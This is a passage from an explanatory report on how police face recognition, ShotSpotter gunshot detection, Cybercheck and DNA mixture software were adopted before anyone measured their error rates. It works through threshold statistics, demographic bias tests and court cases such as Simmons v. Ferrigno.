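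The same gaps affect likelihood ratios. When Geradts used one conversion from scores to ratios for everybody, it overstated the evidence against South Asian and African faces and understated it for European ones. On average across seven systems, a ratio that should have been 1,000 would have been about 2,100 for an Indonesian face and 390 for a Northern European one. Newer software was more accurate but no fairer. The effect was half as large with images from a second generator, so these sizes are rough, but the real photographs mostly showed differences in the same direction.

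Kotwal and Marcel (2025) conclude in *Review of Demographic Fairness in Face Recognition* that training software on equal numbers of faces from each demographic group reduces the accuracy gaps between groups only to some extent. One study they cite reduced racial gaps more by including extra African faces than by balancing the numbers, and another found that using equal numbers of men and women had no effect on the gap between the sexes. Still, some companies in NIST's tests have greatly reduced their gaps within two or three years, while other companies' gaps have grown.

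If police search without a threshold, the false positive rate is 100 percent for every group, so the differences between groups seem to disappear. They probably still affect how convincing the candidates look. In groups where the software tends to rate strangers as more alike, an innocent person at the top of the list will have a higher score, and an officer who trusts scores will have more reason to stop looking.

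### What a match is worth

We can now work out how likely a reported match is to be right. Let p be the chance that the culprit is in the gallery, m the miss rate and f the false positive rate per search. The software correctly reports the culprit in a share p(1 − m) of all searches. It reports an innocent person in a share (1 − p)f, when the culprit was never there to find. If we ignore searches that return the wrong person even though the culprit is enrolled, the chance that a match is right is:

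p(1 − m) / (p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f)

The first row of this table uses NIST's mugshot results and assumes the culprit is in the gallery half the time. The values for poor pictures are illustrative.

| Search | p | m | f | Chance that a match is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good mugshot, strict threshold | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.003 | 99.7% |
| The same, but the culprit is rarely enrolled | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.003 | 77% |
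| Good mugshot, no threshold | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 1 | 50% |
| Poor picture, loose threshold | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 50% |
| Poor picture, no threshold | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 23% |

In the third row, even nearly perfect software is right only half the time, because the search always ranks somebody first and half the time the culprit is not in the gallery. The last figure, 23 percent, is slightly too high. Without a threshold, a search that misses a culprit who is in the gallery also ranks an innocent person first, and counting those searches lowers the figure to 21 percent.

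NIST measures miss rates and false positive rates on its own pictures, but it cannot measure the chance that the person police are looking for is in their gallery. That chance depends on the crime and on whose photographs the police hold. A burglar with several arrests is probably in a mugshot gallery, while a first-time shoplifter is not. A larger gallery raises the chance of including the right person, but it can also raise the false positive rate. Florida's statewide gallery is about 24 times the size of the gallery of 1.6 million that NIST used in its test. If false positives grew in proportion, the same threshold would produce them in about 7 percent of searches instead of 0.3 percent. Some algorithms avoid this by adjusting scores to the gallery, but an agency would have to test its own system to know whether it does.

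Police can also raise f without noticing. Grother describes a Clearview AI procedure in which a search at a threshold of 45 returns nothing, and the user may then lower the threshold to 42 and get two leads. This is sensible if the investigator treats the new leads as weaker, but the lower threshold lets through more strangers, and the detective who receives a name may never learn that the first search found nothing.

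Published error rates are irrelevant for some probe images. In one case, a surveillance picture was too poor to produce results, so a detective who thought the suspect looked like the actor Woody Harrelson searched with a photograph of Harrelson instead. Even if the software worked perfectly, it would then return only people who resemble Harrelson, whether or not the suspect was among them. Predicting how often such searches miss the suspect would also require testing how well detectives recognize celebrity lookalikes.

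### The person who chooses

When police search without a threshold and the culprit is not in the gallery, only the human reviewer can prevent a false match. Grother therefore argues that the accuracy of a police search depends on both the software and the reviewer. NIST's software rankings leave out the reviewer and everything that affects the reviewer's judgment, such as training, fatigue, time limits and how the pictures are displayed.

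People are bad at comparing strangers' faces. A 2018 study that Grother summarizes compared forensic face examiners, other trained reviewers, fingerprint examiners, students and "super-recognizers," people with an unusual natural talent for faces. The examiners and reviewers were not significantly more accurate, in the statistical sense, than the super-recognizers. Individuals varied widely within each group, and four of the groups included somebody with a perfect score. So a police department might gain more by testing its analysts and keeping the best than by training them all.

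The participants in that study judged pairs of pictures. Choosing from a candidate list is harder, because the software has already picked out the strangers who look most like the culprit. In 2015 the psychologist David White and colleagues studied the errors people make when they use face recognition software. Dillon's lawyers cited a 30 percent error rate. If reviewers wrongly picked someone from 30 percent of lists without the culprit and overlooked him in 30 percent of lists with him, the fourth row of the table would describe the whole process, even with perfect software. Having a reviewer who errs that often is still much better than accepting whoever ranks first.

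Human review does not reliably catch the software's mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists points to studies in which people missed many of them, partly because people and software struggle with the same pictures. In some cases, combining the software's results with the judgment of a less accurate person was worse than using the software alone. People also recognize faces of their own race more accurately than other faces, so a reviewer may repeat the software's demographic errors. An officer who has seen a high score may also defer to it.

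NIST (2019) reported that, in its tests of older software, true matches scored no better than false ones for at least 5 percent of images, and a person had to decide. The software has improved since, so that share has presumably fallen. But the images that remain are the hardest, and reviewers are least likely to judge those correctly.

People have some advantages over algorithms. They recognize friends and relatives from pictures that an algorithm could not match, and they can sometimes tell twins apart. Grother also thinks they may be better at ruling somebody out, by finding a small feature that appears in one picture and is missing from the other. Dillon's scar might have been such a feature. Noticing one requires a sharp enough picture and a reviewer who is looking for differences.

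## Why do agencies adopt tools before anyone has tested them?

Agencies adopt untested tools mainly because nobody requires testing first. A drug company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration before it sells a new medicine, but no American agency has to approve face recognition software before a police department uses it. The department itself has to ask for evidence that the software works, and tools often reach officers in ways that leave nobody well placed to ask. Once a tool is in use, officers see the leads it produces but seldom its errors.

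### How tools get past the buyer

In an ordinary purchase, a police chief asks for money and elected officials vote on it. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Putting Innocent People at Risk of Being Incarcerated* (Sanford, 2024), Amanda Wallwin of the Innocence Project urges residents to attend the meetings where local representatives decide whether to fund police technology. A vote gives someone outside the police a chance to ask for a tool's error rate, though it does not guarantee that the tool is tested.

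When a grant from another government pays for a tool, council members have less reason to argue over it. By the time the grant runs out, detectives may depend on the tool.

A free trial removes the check because there is nothing to vote on. An officer can sign up alone, and the department may never find out. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, polled 42 agencies that employ law enforcement officers. Eight owned face recognition systems and another 12 used somebody else's, according to FEDweek, a news service for federal employees. Only one, Immigration and Customs Enforcement, could track which outside systems its staff used. Officials at another agency first told GAO that their employees used none, then polled them and learned of more than 1,000 searches. These figures cover all outside systems, not only free trials, but an agency cannot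 have tested a system it did not know its staff were using.

When a department buys from one vendor without inviting others to bid, it skips the comparison between products. This matters for face recognition because NIST found far larger demographic gaps in some algorithms than in others, and a buyer who looks at only one product cannot know whether its gaps are large or small.

A department that joins a neighbor's system doesn't buy anything, so it skips the purchasing process. By mid-2022, 263 local departments were using the face recognition system run by the sheriff of Pinellas County, Florida, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. Wired has reported that nobody audits the system for misuse. In Robert Dillon's case, IDEMIA supplied the algorithm, Pinellas ran the system, a Jacksonville analyst made the search and a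 Jacksonville Beach officer acted on the result. Each could assume that somebody else had checked how well the system worked. Pinellas was in the best position to check, but a realistic test would have required it to know what pictures the 263 departments were submitting.

When an outsider runs the search, a police department can use the results without ever deciding to adopt the technology. The Maryland detectives who sought Kimberlee Williams's arrest had no contract with whoever ran the search, and Fargo's detectives relied on software that belonged to West Fargo. Even if a department has a careful policy for its own system, it can receive a name from a system the policy does not cover.

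### Searching first, training later

Federal agencies have more money and lawyers than a small-town police department, but they also started using face recognition before they were ready. GAO's *Facial Recognition Services* (2023) covers seven agencies in the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security that used four outside services between October 2019 and March 2022. All seven began without requiring training in face recognition. Staff at the six agencies with usable records ran about 60,000 searches before their agencies required training.

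At the FBI, only 10 of the 196 people who had used one of the services had completed training. The bureau had told its ethics and privacy reviewers that certain staff had to take the training, but it had only recommended it. Three of the seven agencies had a policy or guidance on face recognition that addressed civil rights.

The agencies have since fixed much of this. In December 2023 the FBI began requiring training for staff who use these services, and the Justice Department issued an interim policy for all its agencies. Customs and Border Protection let its subscriptions to two services expire and wrote a training course. By January 2026 GAO had closed seven of its ten recommendations, and the three still open concerned privacy.

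GAO made ten recommendations but did not ask any agency to measure how often its searches led to the wrong person, so an agency could follow all ten and still not know its error rate.

### Who gains and who pays

A department solves a case and can announce an arrest when a lead works, but the person arrested suffers most of the harm when it fails. Jalil Richardson reportedly lost his job and his home, while the officer who had sought Dillon's warrant got a promotion.

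Some of the cost comes back to the agency, as happened to the sheriff's office in Jefferson Parish after Randal Quran Reid's arrest. But lawsuits usually come long after the purchase, taxpayers or insurers generally pay, and many people never sue, so a chief deciding whether to try a new tool has little reason to think about lawsuits.

Vendors have even less reason to look for errors. Chris Fabricant of the Innocence Project said in 2024 that companies were making claims supported only by "self-funded literature," and that officials who had spent a lot of money on a tool were then encouraged to praise it. He named no company and gave no figures, but his point about officials is plausible, because officials who have spent public money on a tool have little to gain from a test that might show it doesn't work.

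Claims of the kind he meant are easy to find. CaraComp sells face comparison software, and its article *Facial recognition technology* (2026) sensibly warns that a search result is not proof. The same website carries praise from an unnamed "Security Team Lead," who credits the product with "99.5% accuracy" across millions of images. A buyer could not interpret that number without knowing the threshold, the false positive rate and the quality of the images.

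NIST's independent tests help, but companies choose which algorithms to submit, and an agency may run an older version. Britain's police database used version 5.5 of a program by the German company Cognitec when the current version was 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Cognitec's marketing manager said that later versions were more accurate and much less biased. If so, anyone who relied on a test of the newest version would have overestimated how well the police's version worked.

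Vendors often treat the workings of their software as trade secrets, which is less of an obstacle to testing than it sounds. Researchers can run a black-box study without knowing how an algorithm works. The buyer needs permission to run its own pictures through the software and to publish the results. A department has the most power to insist on those terms before it signs, and it can do so without seeing a line of code. (Secrecy causes different problems once a defendant asks for the software.)

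These problems can arise without a profit motive. Nobody sold hair comparison to the FBI. The bureau's own laboratory practiced the method, taught it to state examiners and judged whether it was good enough. Like many American crime laboratories, it belonged to a law enforcement agency, so its examiners worked for the organization that wanted the case solved. The laboratory had no strong reason to look for its own errors, even after a forensic scientist complained in 1985. DNA testing exposed those errors after defendants and their lawyers pressed for it.

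Police who use face recognition are in much the same position as that laboratory. They run the searches, decide whether the results are good enough, and hold the records that would show how often those results were wrong.

### What happened when Britain ran a test

Britain's Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, eventually commissioned a proper test of the face search that police use nationwide. Police chiefs acted on the result, then changed their minds within about a month.

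The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody photographs. The Home Office added face search to it in 2013 and upgraded the algorithm in 2021, according to its *Summary* (2025). *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that the Home Office's own tests in 2022 found that the new version returned seven times as many correct matches, but produced more false positives for women than for men and performed unevenly across racial groups. The Home Office commissioned an independent test in winter 2023, about ten years after it added face search, while planning to increase the number of searches significantly.

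*Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, reports a careful test. The laboratory used pictures of 401 volunteers, who were actors, extras and police cadets, to search a gallery of about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of men and women from three ethnic groups. The gallery included the volunteer's photograph in 3,513 searches and left it out in 3,914.

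When the laboratory set no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. A vendor could truthfully advertise that as 99.9 percent accuracy. The table shows the results when the laboratory applied thresholds, with false positives counted per search, as NIST does.

| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, everyone | Asian | Black | White | Black women | White women |
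|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 2.4% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

News reports concentrated on the results at the 0.80 threshold, where false positives were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for White women. The gap is real, but the ratio is imprecise because the laboratory ran only roughly 800 searches for White women who were not in the database, so a rate of 0.1 percent means about one false positive. At 0.70 the ratio falls to about five, but nearly three-quarters of the searches for Black women who were not in the database returned somebody. Lowering the threshold makes the software look fairer by this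 ratio while putting far more innocent people of every group on candidate lists.

The averages also hide differences within ethnic groups. At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 0.4 percent for Black men and 5.3 percent for Asian men. It was 5.2 percent for people in their twenties and 0.1 percent for those over 41. The person at risk is usually someone in the gallery who resembles the person in the probe image and often shares their sex and ethnicity.

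Real searches could easily do worse. The volunteers' pictures were in focus and had about 200 pixels between the eyes, far more than most crime scene stills have. The national gallery is also about 100 times the size of the test gallery. Black women made up about 1 percent of arrests in the figures the laboratory cites. If they make up the same share of the 19 million photographs, police are searching about 190,000 pictures of them, six times as many as in the test.

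### The threshold goes up, then down

The Home Office saw draft results in March 2024, according to a minister's written answer to Parliament, *Police* (Jones, 2026). Police chiefs learned of them that September. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, then ordered a higher match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56 percent to 14 percent. Forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads," and the council reversed its decision the following month.

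According to the council's documents, which Wilding and Boffey obtained, the higher threshold reduced the effect of bias by race, age and sex but had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness." Within weeks, forces could count the leads they had lost, but they had no comparable count of the innocent people the higher threshold had kept off candidate lists.

The published accounts do not show how many of the lost leads were any good, but the laboratory's figures allow a rough estimate. At a threshold of 0.90, searches on its pictures still found 91.9 percent of the people who were in the gallery. If real searches behaved the same way, and the council went no higher than 0.90, searches before the change could have found the right person at most about 15 times in 100 (14 divided by 0.919). Of the 56 searches in every 100 that returned someone, at least about 41 would then have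 returned only the wrong people.

More likely, real probe images are much worse than the laboratory's, so many true matches score too low to pass a strict threshold. In that case the forces were right that they were losing good leads. But the laboratory's low error rates wouldn't apply to their searches, and the forces hadn't measured how many of the recovered leads were false. They could have done so by following up a sample of the candidates that the stricter threshold had removed.

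The Home Office and the police chiefs have refused to say what threshold forces now use. The Home Office said that at the operational setting the software finds the true match in over 99 percent of searches. In the laboratory's test, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of around 0.80 and below, where false positives begin. CaraComp, citing the police inspectorate, reports that British police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 and that 74 percent returned at least one possible match. That percentage is higher than it was before the chiefs raised the threshold, though the two percentages may be based on different ways of counting searches.

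Few people outside the police and the Home Office knew about this. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, learned of the bias about a week before the government published the test in December 2025. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the office earlier, despite its regular meetings with the Home Office and police.

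Meanwhile, police forces were under pressure to run more face searches. In 2025, when police chiefs already knew of the bias, the inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" the searches and to check images against the database before closing an investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*.

### Does human review make up for it?

The Home Office's main defense is that the software never makes decisions. A trained operator reviews the candidates, an investigating officer reviews them again, and both must find other evidence before they act. This design is reasonable and may well have prevented many mistakes. But the laboratory did not test the operators, so nobody knows how many false candidates they reject. Center on Privacy & Technology's *A Forensic Without the Science*, a Georgetown Law study of American police, warns that the software and the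 person may each compound the other's mistakes.

In November 2026, inspectors published their findings on how the safeguards work in practice. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian report, some investigators did not know that a search result was intelligence rather than evidence. Some did not look for enough supporting evidence, and in a small number of cases officers relied so heavily on the result that they took inappropriate action. Users had also submitted blurred images and images with several faces. A year earlier, the Home Office had said that all users of the database receive training.

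By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database. That is reassuring only if forces would have noticed and reported such arrests. When a member of Parliament asked whether the government had estimated how many people police had misidentified because of the bias, the minister gave no estimate but said inspectors would look at whether the bias had affected anyone. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, which represents the elected officials who oversee local forces, concluded that police had deployed the technology "without adequate safeguards in place."

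The government has handled the replacement better. It chose an IDEMIA algorithm in an open competition, based partly on each bidder's results in Home Office tests, according to the department's *Summary* (2025) of that evaluation. The laboratory then tested the algorithm before police began using it, and found settings at which accuracy was high and did not differ significantly between demographic groups. Someone still has to keep the software at those settings when police forces ask for more leads.

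### The agencies' case for not waiting

Police have a serious argument for adopting tools early. Face searches can identify a suspect when a picture is the only evidence, and can help find missing people or identify the dead. According to a British government guide, *Police use of facial recognition*, quick identifications also free officers for other work. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) credits the technology with helping to catch thousands of dangerous criminals every year. If that is roughly right, a long delay would have left some of those people free to hurt others.

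The benefits of face searches are a good reason to use them, but they don't justify using them without measuring errors. The count of criminals caught leaves out the cases that went wrong and the hours detectives spent on the wrong person. Testing also helps police catch people by showing which software and threshold find the most culprits for a given number of false leads.

A small budget excuses some agencies more than others. A police department with 20 officers cannot recruit 400 volunteers for a test, but it can read NIST's results and ask whoever runs a shared system to test it. One national test served every force in Britain, and the 263 departments that used the Pinellas system could have shared the cost of another. Lack of money does not explain why a national ministry ran searches for about ten years before it commissioned an independent test, or why 186 of the 196 people at the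 FBI who had used a face recognition service had not completed training.

The agencies' strongest argument is that realistic test data is scarce. Few collections have pictures as bad as those from real crime scenes and also identify the people in them with certainty, which is why Geradts used imaginary people. The National Physical Laboratory used real volunteers, but their photographs were better than typical crime-scene pictures.

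Police are better placed than anyone else to test facial recognition under realistic conditions, because they already hold surveillance pictures from cases in which DNA or fingerprints later identified the culprit. An agency could run those pictures through its system to learn how often the software finds the right person. It could then remove the culprit's photographs from the gallery and repeat the search to learn how often the software, and the officer reviewing its results, would pick somebody else. Solved cases probably have better pictures than unsolved ones, so the results would somewhat overstate the system's accuracy, but the test would still be closer to police work than one on mugshots.

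An agency could also learn from ordinary use if it recorded what happened after each search. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) calls on all forces to test routinely for bias and discriminatory outcomes. But according to CaraComp, the inspectors found that forces do not always log their searches. Without those records, police could run another 291,341 searches without learning how many of the possible matches were right.

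## Did gunshot detection and DNA software follow the same course?

Gunshot detection has largely followed the same course as hair and bite-mark comparison. Cities bought it, and prosecutors used it in court, without an independent measurement of how often its alerts were false. DNA analysis began in much the same way in the late 1980s, but scientists found its weaknesses within a few years and laboratories corrected most of them. The software that laboratories now use on mixed DNA samples falls between these two cases.

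### How ShotSpotter decides that a sound is a gunshot

ShotSpotter, the best-known gunshot detection system, uses microphones mounted high above the street. Each microphone records the exact time it picks up a sudden, sharp sound, and the company's software compares these times to locate the source. Sound travels about 340 meters per second, so if a bang reaches one microphone a tenth of a second before another, its source is about 34 meters closer to the first. All the places that fit that difference form a curve on the map. A third microphone gives another curve, and the source should lie where the curves cross, unless echoes from buildings have distorted the timing.

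Telling whether the sound was a gunshot is harder, because fireworks and backfiring cars are also sudden and sharp. Software discards the obvious non-gunshots. Employees of the manufacturer, SoundThinking, then have less than a minute to listen to a clip, look at its waveform and decide whether to alert the police. The clip runs from one second before the sound to one second after it, according to *ShotSpotter* (2026), the New York police department's policy on the system. The news agency AP reported that the company's guidance told reviewers to consider whether the waveform looked like "a sideways Christmas tree" and whether they were 100 percent certain.

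This makes ShotSpotter partly a subjective method in PCAST's sense, like hair comparison. The New York police planned to say in their policy that the system does not use artificial intelligence. They removed the sentence after public comments pointed out that the term has no standard definition.

### The case against Silvon Simmons

On April 1, 2016, Joseph Ferrigno, a police officer in Rochester, New York, followed a car that looked like one linked to a wanted man. Silvon Simmons, a passenger, got out and ran, and Ferrigno shot him three times. Ferrigno said Simmons had fired first. Simmons said he had no gun and had not known the man chasing him was a police officer. Police found a pistol a few feet from where he fell, but testing excluded him as a source of the DNA on it.

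Ferrigno had fired four times, so a recording of a fifth shot would support his account. ShotSpotter's software had picked up three sounds, labeled them a helicopter and sent no alert. According to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of New York in *Simmons v. Ferrigno* (2023), a police official then asked the company to listen to a longer stretch of audio "for additional shots." Shortly before 1 a.m., an employee changed the label to "Multiple Gunshots," with the note "per customer," and raised the count from three to four. A company engineer, Paul Greene, later reported five.

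The official had not told the company how many shots he expected, and its employees denied altering the audio. The recording contains five audible bursts. But the employees knew that a customer was looking for more gunshots, and nobody had measured how often they relabel harmless noises as gunshots in that situation.

Jurors went back to the recording several times over four days of deliberation. They acquitted Simmons of attempted murder but convicted him of possessing the gun. In February 2018 Judge Christopher Ciaccio threw out the conviction. He objected that the count had depended on subjective judgment and that the case "did not have buttressing evidence" (*Judge tosses conviction of man accused of shooting at cop*, Democrat and Chronicle, 2018). The defense had also received only eight seconds of audio, too little to show what other noises the sensors had picked up that night. Prosecutors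 conceded that they could not prove their case without ShotSpotter, and the judge dismissed the case against Simmons, who had been in custody throughout.

In his lawsuit against the officers and the city, the judge let jurors hear the recording in 2024 but barred ShotSpotter's employees from giving an expert opinion that the sounds were gunshots. The jury sided with the officers, and the appeals court upheld the verdict in June 2025. In *Court to ShotSpotter Critics*, SoundThinking's chief executive, Clark, and a colleague, Dooher, called the technology "court-tested and court-approved."

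In *Simmons v. Ferrigno* (2025), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that the recording was relevant, which it called "a low threshold, easily satisfied," and left its reliability to the jury. The court did not decide whether the gunshot detection company's staff can tell gunshots from other noises. Neither jury settled whether Simmons fired, because the criminal jury had to be sure beyond a reasonable doubt and the civil jury needed only to find one account more likely.

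ShotSpotter has figured in other weak prosecutions. Michael Williams spent a year in jail on a murder charge that relied on ShotSpotter, although no witness or physical evidence implicated him, according to *SoundThinking's Black-Box Gunshot Detection Method* (Max, 2023). Brendan Max runs the forensic science division of the Cook County, Illinois, public defender's office, so he has a side in these disputes. In 2025 a Bronx judge threw out a gun conviction in a case where ShotSpotter had classified the sound as "other," according to *NY state judge tosses gun case over lack of evidence* (Loudon, 2025).

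### What the accuracy figures count

SoundThinking says its system is 97 percent accurate. The company hired Edgeworth Analytics to check the claim, and the firm's *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022) reported 97.69 percent accuracy and a 0.36 percent false alert rate across 672,496 alerts from 2019 to 2021. But an alert counted as false only if a police department reported it and the company's review agreed. Officers who find an empty street usually can't tell whether the sound was a gunshot or a firecracker, so they have no error to report.

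Edgeworth tested whether departments that rarely report errors had inflated the result. Leaving them out lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. That check would detect a few inattentive departments, but not a problem that all departments share.

New York City police officers responded to 940 gunshot alerts in June 2023, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*. They confirmed 122 shootings (13 percent), judged 47 alerts unfounded (5 percent) and could not confirm the other 771 (82 percent). The share of false alerts that month could therefore have been anywhere from 5 percent, about 14 times Edgeworth's figure, to 87 percent.

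The police objected that some unconfirmed alerts were real shootings, which is surely true, since not every shot leaves a casing, victim or witness. They also said that evidence sometimes turned up later, but they had not kept records of how often. They valued the system mainly for its speed. The auditors found that officers reached ShotSpotter alerts 1 minute 38 seconds faster than 911 reports of outdoor gunfire, far less than the five minutes that public data had suggested.

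New York's contract requires ShotSpotter to detect 90 percent of outdoor gunfire. The city calculates the rate by dividing alerts by alerts plus missed shootings, so false alerts raise the score. In January 2022 the system sent 102 alerts in Manhattan and missed 20 shootings, so it scored 84 percent (102 divided by 122). If it had also sent 100 false alerts about fireworks, it would have scored 91 percent and met the target.

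Studies elsewhere have similar gaps. A 2021 study by the MacArthur Justice Center found that 89 percent of Chicago's alerts led police to no gun crime, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2026). In Fayetteville, North Carolina, alerts without an accompanying 911 call led police to less evidence and fewer victims. But the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Wilson Center Releases Independent Evaluation of Fayetteville's ShotSpotter Installation* cautions that the evaluators lacked comparable results for 911 calls alone, which may also often turn up nothing.

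The company could run a better test fairly cheaply by mixing recordings of known gunshots and fireworks into its reviewers' ordinary work, without telling them, and publishing how many they got wrong.

### What cities did

Chicago ended its ShotSpotter contract in September 2024, when Mayor Brandon Johnson dismissed the sensors as "walkie-talkies on a stick" (Hecke, 2026, *Chicago voters to weigh in on restoring gunshot-detection technology*). A month earlier, police had gone to a murder scene only because of an alert, as nobody had called 911. On November 3, 2026, voters overwhelmingly supported bringing gunshot detection back in a non-binding vote (CBS News, *Chicago voters back return of gunshot detection technology*). Two weeks later, the city council gave the chief procurement officer 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay (Lum, 2026, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline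 for ShotSpotter replacement*).

Detroit's city council voted five to four in June 2026 to renew the city's ShotSpotter contract for $2.1 million, according to WRGA's *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to renew ShotSpotter gunshot detection contract* (2026). A month earlier, the Ford School had reported that researchers found no meaningful effect on how fast Detroit's officers responded.

On December 2, 2026, Phoenix's council voted 8–1 to spend up to $6.1 million over five years on a rival system, FireFLY. *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech* (Buchanan, 2026) cites a 2026 review that found no consistent reduction in crime from gunshot detection, though most of that research concerns ShotSpotter. Phoenix police say their own evaluation found response times in targeted areas fell from 18 minutes to 12. Neither finding shows how often FireFLY alerts are wrong.

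### Cybercheck

The Canadian company Global Intelligence claimed that its Cybercheck tool could place suspects at crime scenes using online data. The tool assembled a "cyber profile" of a person from names, email addresses, phone numbers and other identifiers, then produced a report that the profile had connected to wireless devices near the scene. In Akron, Ohio, prosecutors charged a man named Mendoza with murder after a 2022 report placed his profile near a shooting that had happened more than two years earlier, according to an article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. When reporters asked how the tool could determine this, an employee answered that there was "no specific single source of information" for such connections.

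Without a source, nobody could check the claim against a phone company's or router's records. According to the AI Incident Database, defense lawyers in another Akron case demanded the program's code and accused its founder, Adam Mosher, of lying under oath about his expertise. Mosher did not answer questions about the accusation, and the company declined to comment on pending cases.

Prosecutors in the same county withdrew Cybercheck evidence from four murder cases after defense lawyers challenged its reliability, according to a timeline in the AI Incident Database. The defense raised no challenge in two other murder cases there. Gomez (2024) reported in *News 12 uncovers 'questionable' AI evidence used by state police* that New York's state police relied on Cybercheck for an arrest in a 2003 murder even though they knew prosecutors had concerns about it.

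### How DNA analysis earned its reputation

Early DNA evidence was also weaker than it sounded. In *People v. Castro*, a 1989 murder case in the Bronx, a private laboratory matched blood on the defendant's watch to a victim. Scientists who had testified for opposite sides met without the lawyers and agreed that the data were not good enough to support a match. The judge excluded the match. Castro later pleaded guilty, so the match may well have been correct even though the laboratory's procedure could not establish it.

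The next dispute was over how laboratories calculated the rarity of a DNA profile. They multiplied the frequencies of its separate parts, as Raymond Rawson had done with bite marks. Some geneticists objected that the parts might not be independent, because people tend to have children within their own ethnic groups. In 1992 a committee of the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, recommended accrediting and regularly testing laboratories, and using cautious frequencies until researchers had better data. Researchers then collected profiles from many populations, and in 1996 a second committee concluded that multiplying was sound with a correction for shared ancestry.

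In 1994 Congress told the FBI to set standards for DNA laboratories. Standards that took effect in 1998 required laboratories to validate their methods before using them on cases and to test their analysts regularly. Laboratories still make mistakes with DNA, such as swapping samples, but they no longer have to guess how rare a profile is.

### Mixtures

A sample from a doorknob or a weapon often contains DNA from several people, which the analyst has to tell apart. NIST's *Scientific Foundation Reviews* warns that such samples can be difficult to interpret reliably. In a 2011 experiment, Itiel Dror and Greg Hampikian gave 17 analysts a DNA mixture from a real rape case without telling them about the case. The original analysts had said that the suspect could not be excluded, but only one of the 17 agreed.

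Laboratories now use software that reports a likelihood ratio, which here compares the suspect with a random stranger as a source of the DNA. For example, a mixture of two people's DNA might show variants A, B and C at one position, each with a frequency of 10 percent. The victim has A and B, so the other person supplied C. Everyone has two variants at each position, so that person must have C twice, or C with A or B. The chance that a random stranger fits is 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.05. If the suspect has A and C, he fits, and the ratio is 1 divided by 0.05, or 20. Ten independent positions like this would give a ratio of about 10 trillion.

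Tiny samples complicate this because the test may miss a variant. Suppose the suspect has C and D, but D does not appear. If the test misses variants 10 percent of the time, the ratio at this position is about 1.5, which counts slightly against him. If it misses them 1 percent of the time, the ratio is about 0.2, which counts in his favor. Programs estimate such probabilities differently, so they can give different results for the same sample. In a New York murder case that PCAST discussed, one program linked the defendant to a sample from under the victim's fingernails, and another found no support for a link.

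PCAST concluded in 2016 that the leading programs were reliable only within the range that studies had covered, which was up to three contributors, with the smallest supplying at least 20 percent of the DNA. In 2018, the developers of one program, STRmix, responded with results from 2,825 mixtures of three to six people, which 31 laboratories had made for their own validation tests. Although the developers were analyzing their own product, they provided a great deal of the kind of evidence PCAST had asked for. No comparable body of evidence exists for bite-mark analysis.

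### Errors in the code

Testing did not catch every error before laboratories began using the software. In 2015 authorities in Queensland, Australia, confirmed that a programming error had produced incorrect DNA interpretations in at least 60 cases, according to Max. Defense lawyers have cited such errors when asking to inspect the software's source code. In February 2021 a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to disclose the code of another program, TrueAllele, to the defense under a protective order.

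The prosecutor, Elson, asked the court to reconsider. She argued in *State's Brief and Appendix in Support of Motion for Reconsideration* that the known errors in STRmix and in a New York program called FST had been found by testing rather than by reading code. She cited a DNA commission that did not consider examining source code useful in court. Part of her evidence came from STRmix's developers, who have a stake in the dispute.

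Elson is probably right that testing finds most errors, but in her own example, FST contained an undocumented routine that anyone relying on the documentation would not have known to test for. The STRmix developers she quoted called the routine "largely innocuous." Someone who reads the code can learn which unusual samples to test. The court was also concerned that TrueAllele's creator, Mark Perlin, had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies of it and had guided the seventh.

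### Why DNA turned out differently

Much of the difference comes from whether people outside forensics used the method. Biologists and doctors relied on DNA analysis for their own work, so defense lawyers could find experts who understood it and did not earn their living from police laboratories. The only experts on bite marks were forensic dentists, and most experts on gunshot classification work for SoundThinking.

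DNA software is also easy to test, since a laboratory can mix samples from known people and check the software's answers, but gunshot detection would be too, and Cybercheck could have been tried on volunteers who knew where they had been. Laboratories tested DNA methods thoroughly because a judge had excluded a match, outside scientists kept objecting, and federal standards then required testing. New York's contract, by comparison, penalizes SoundThinking for missing gunshots but not for false alerts.

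### Knives and body cameras

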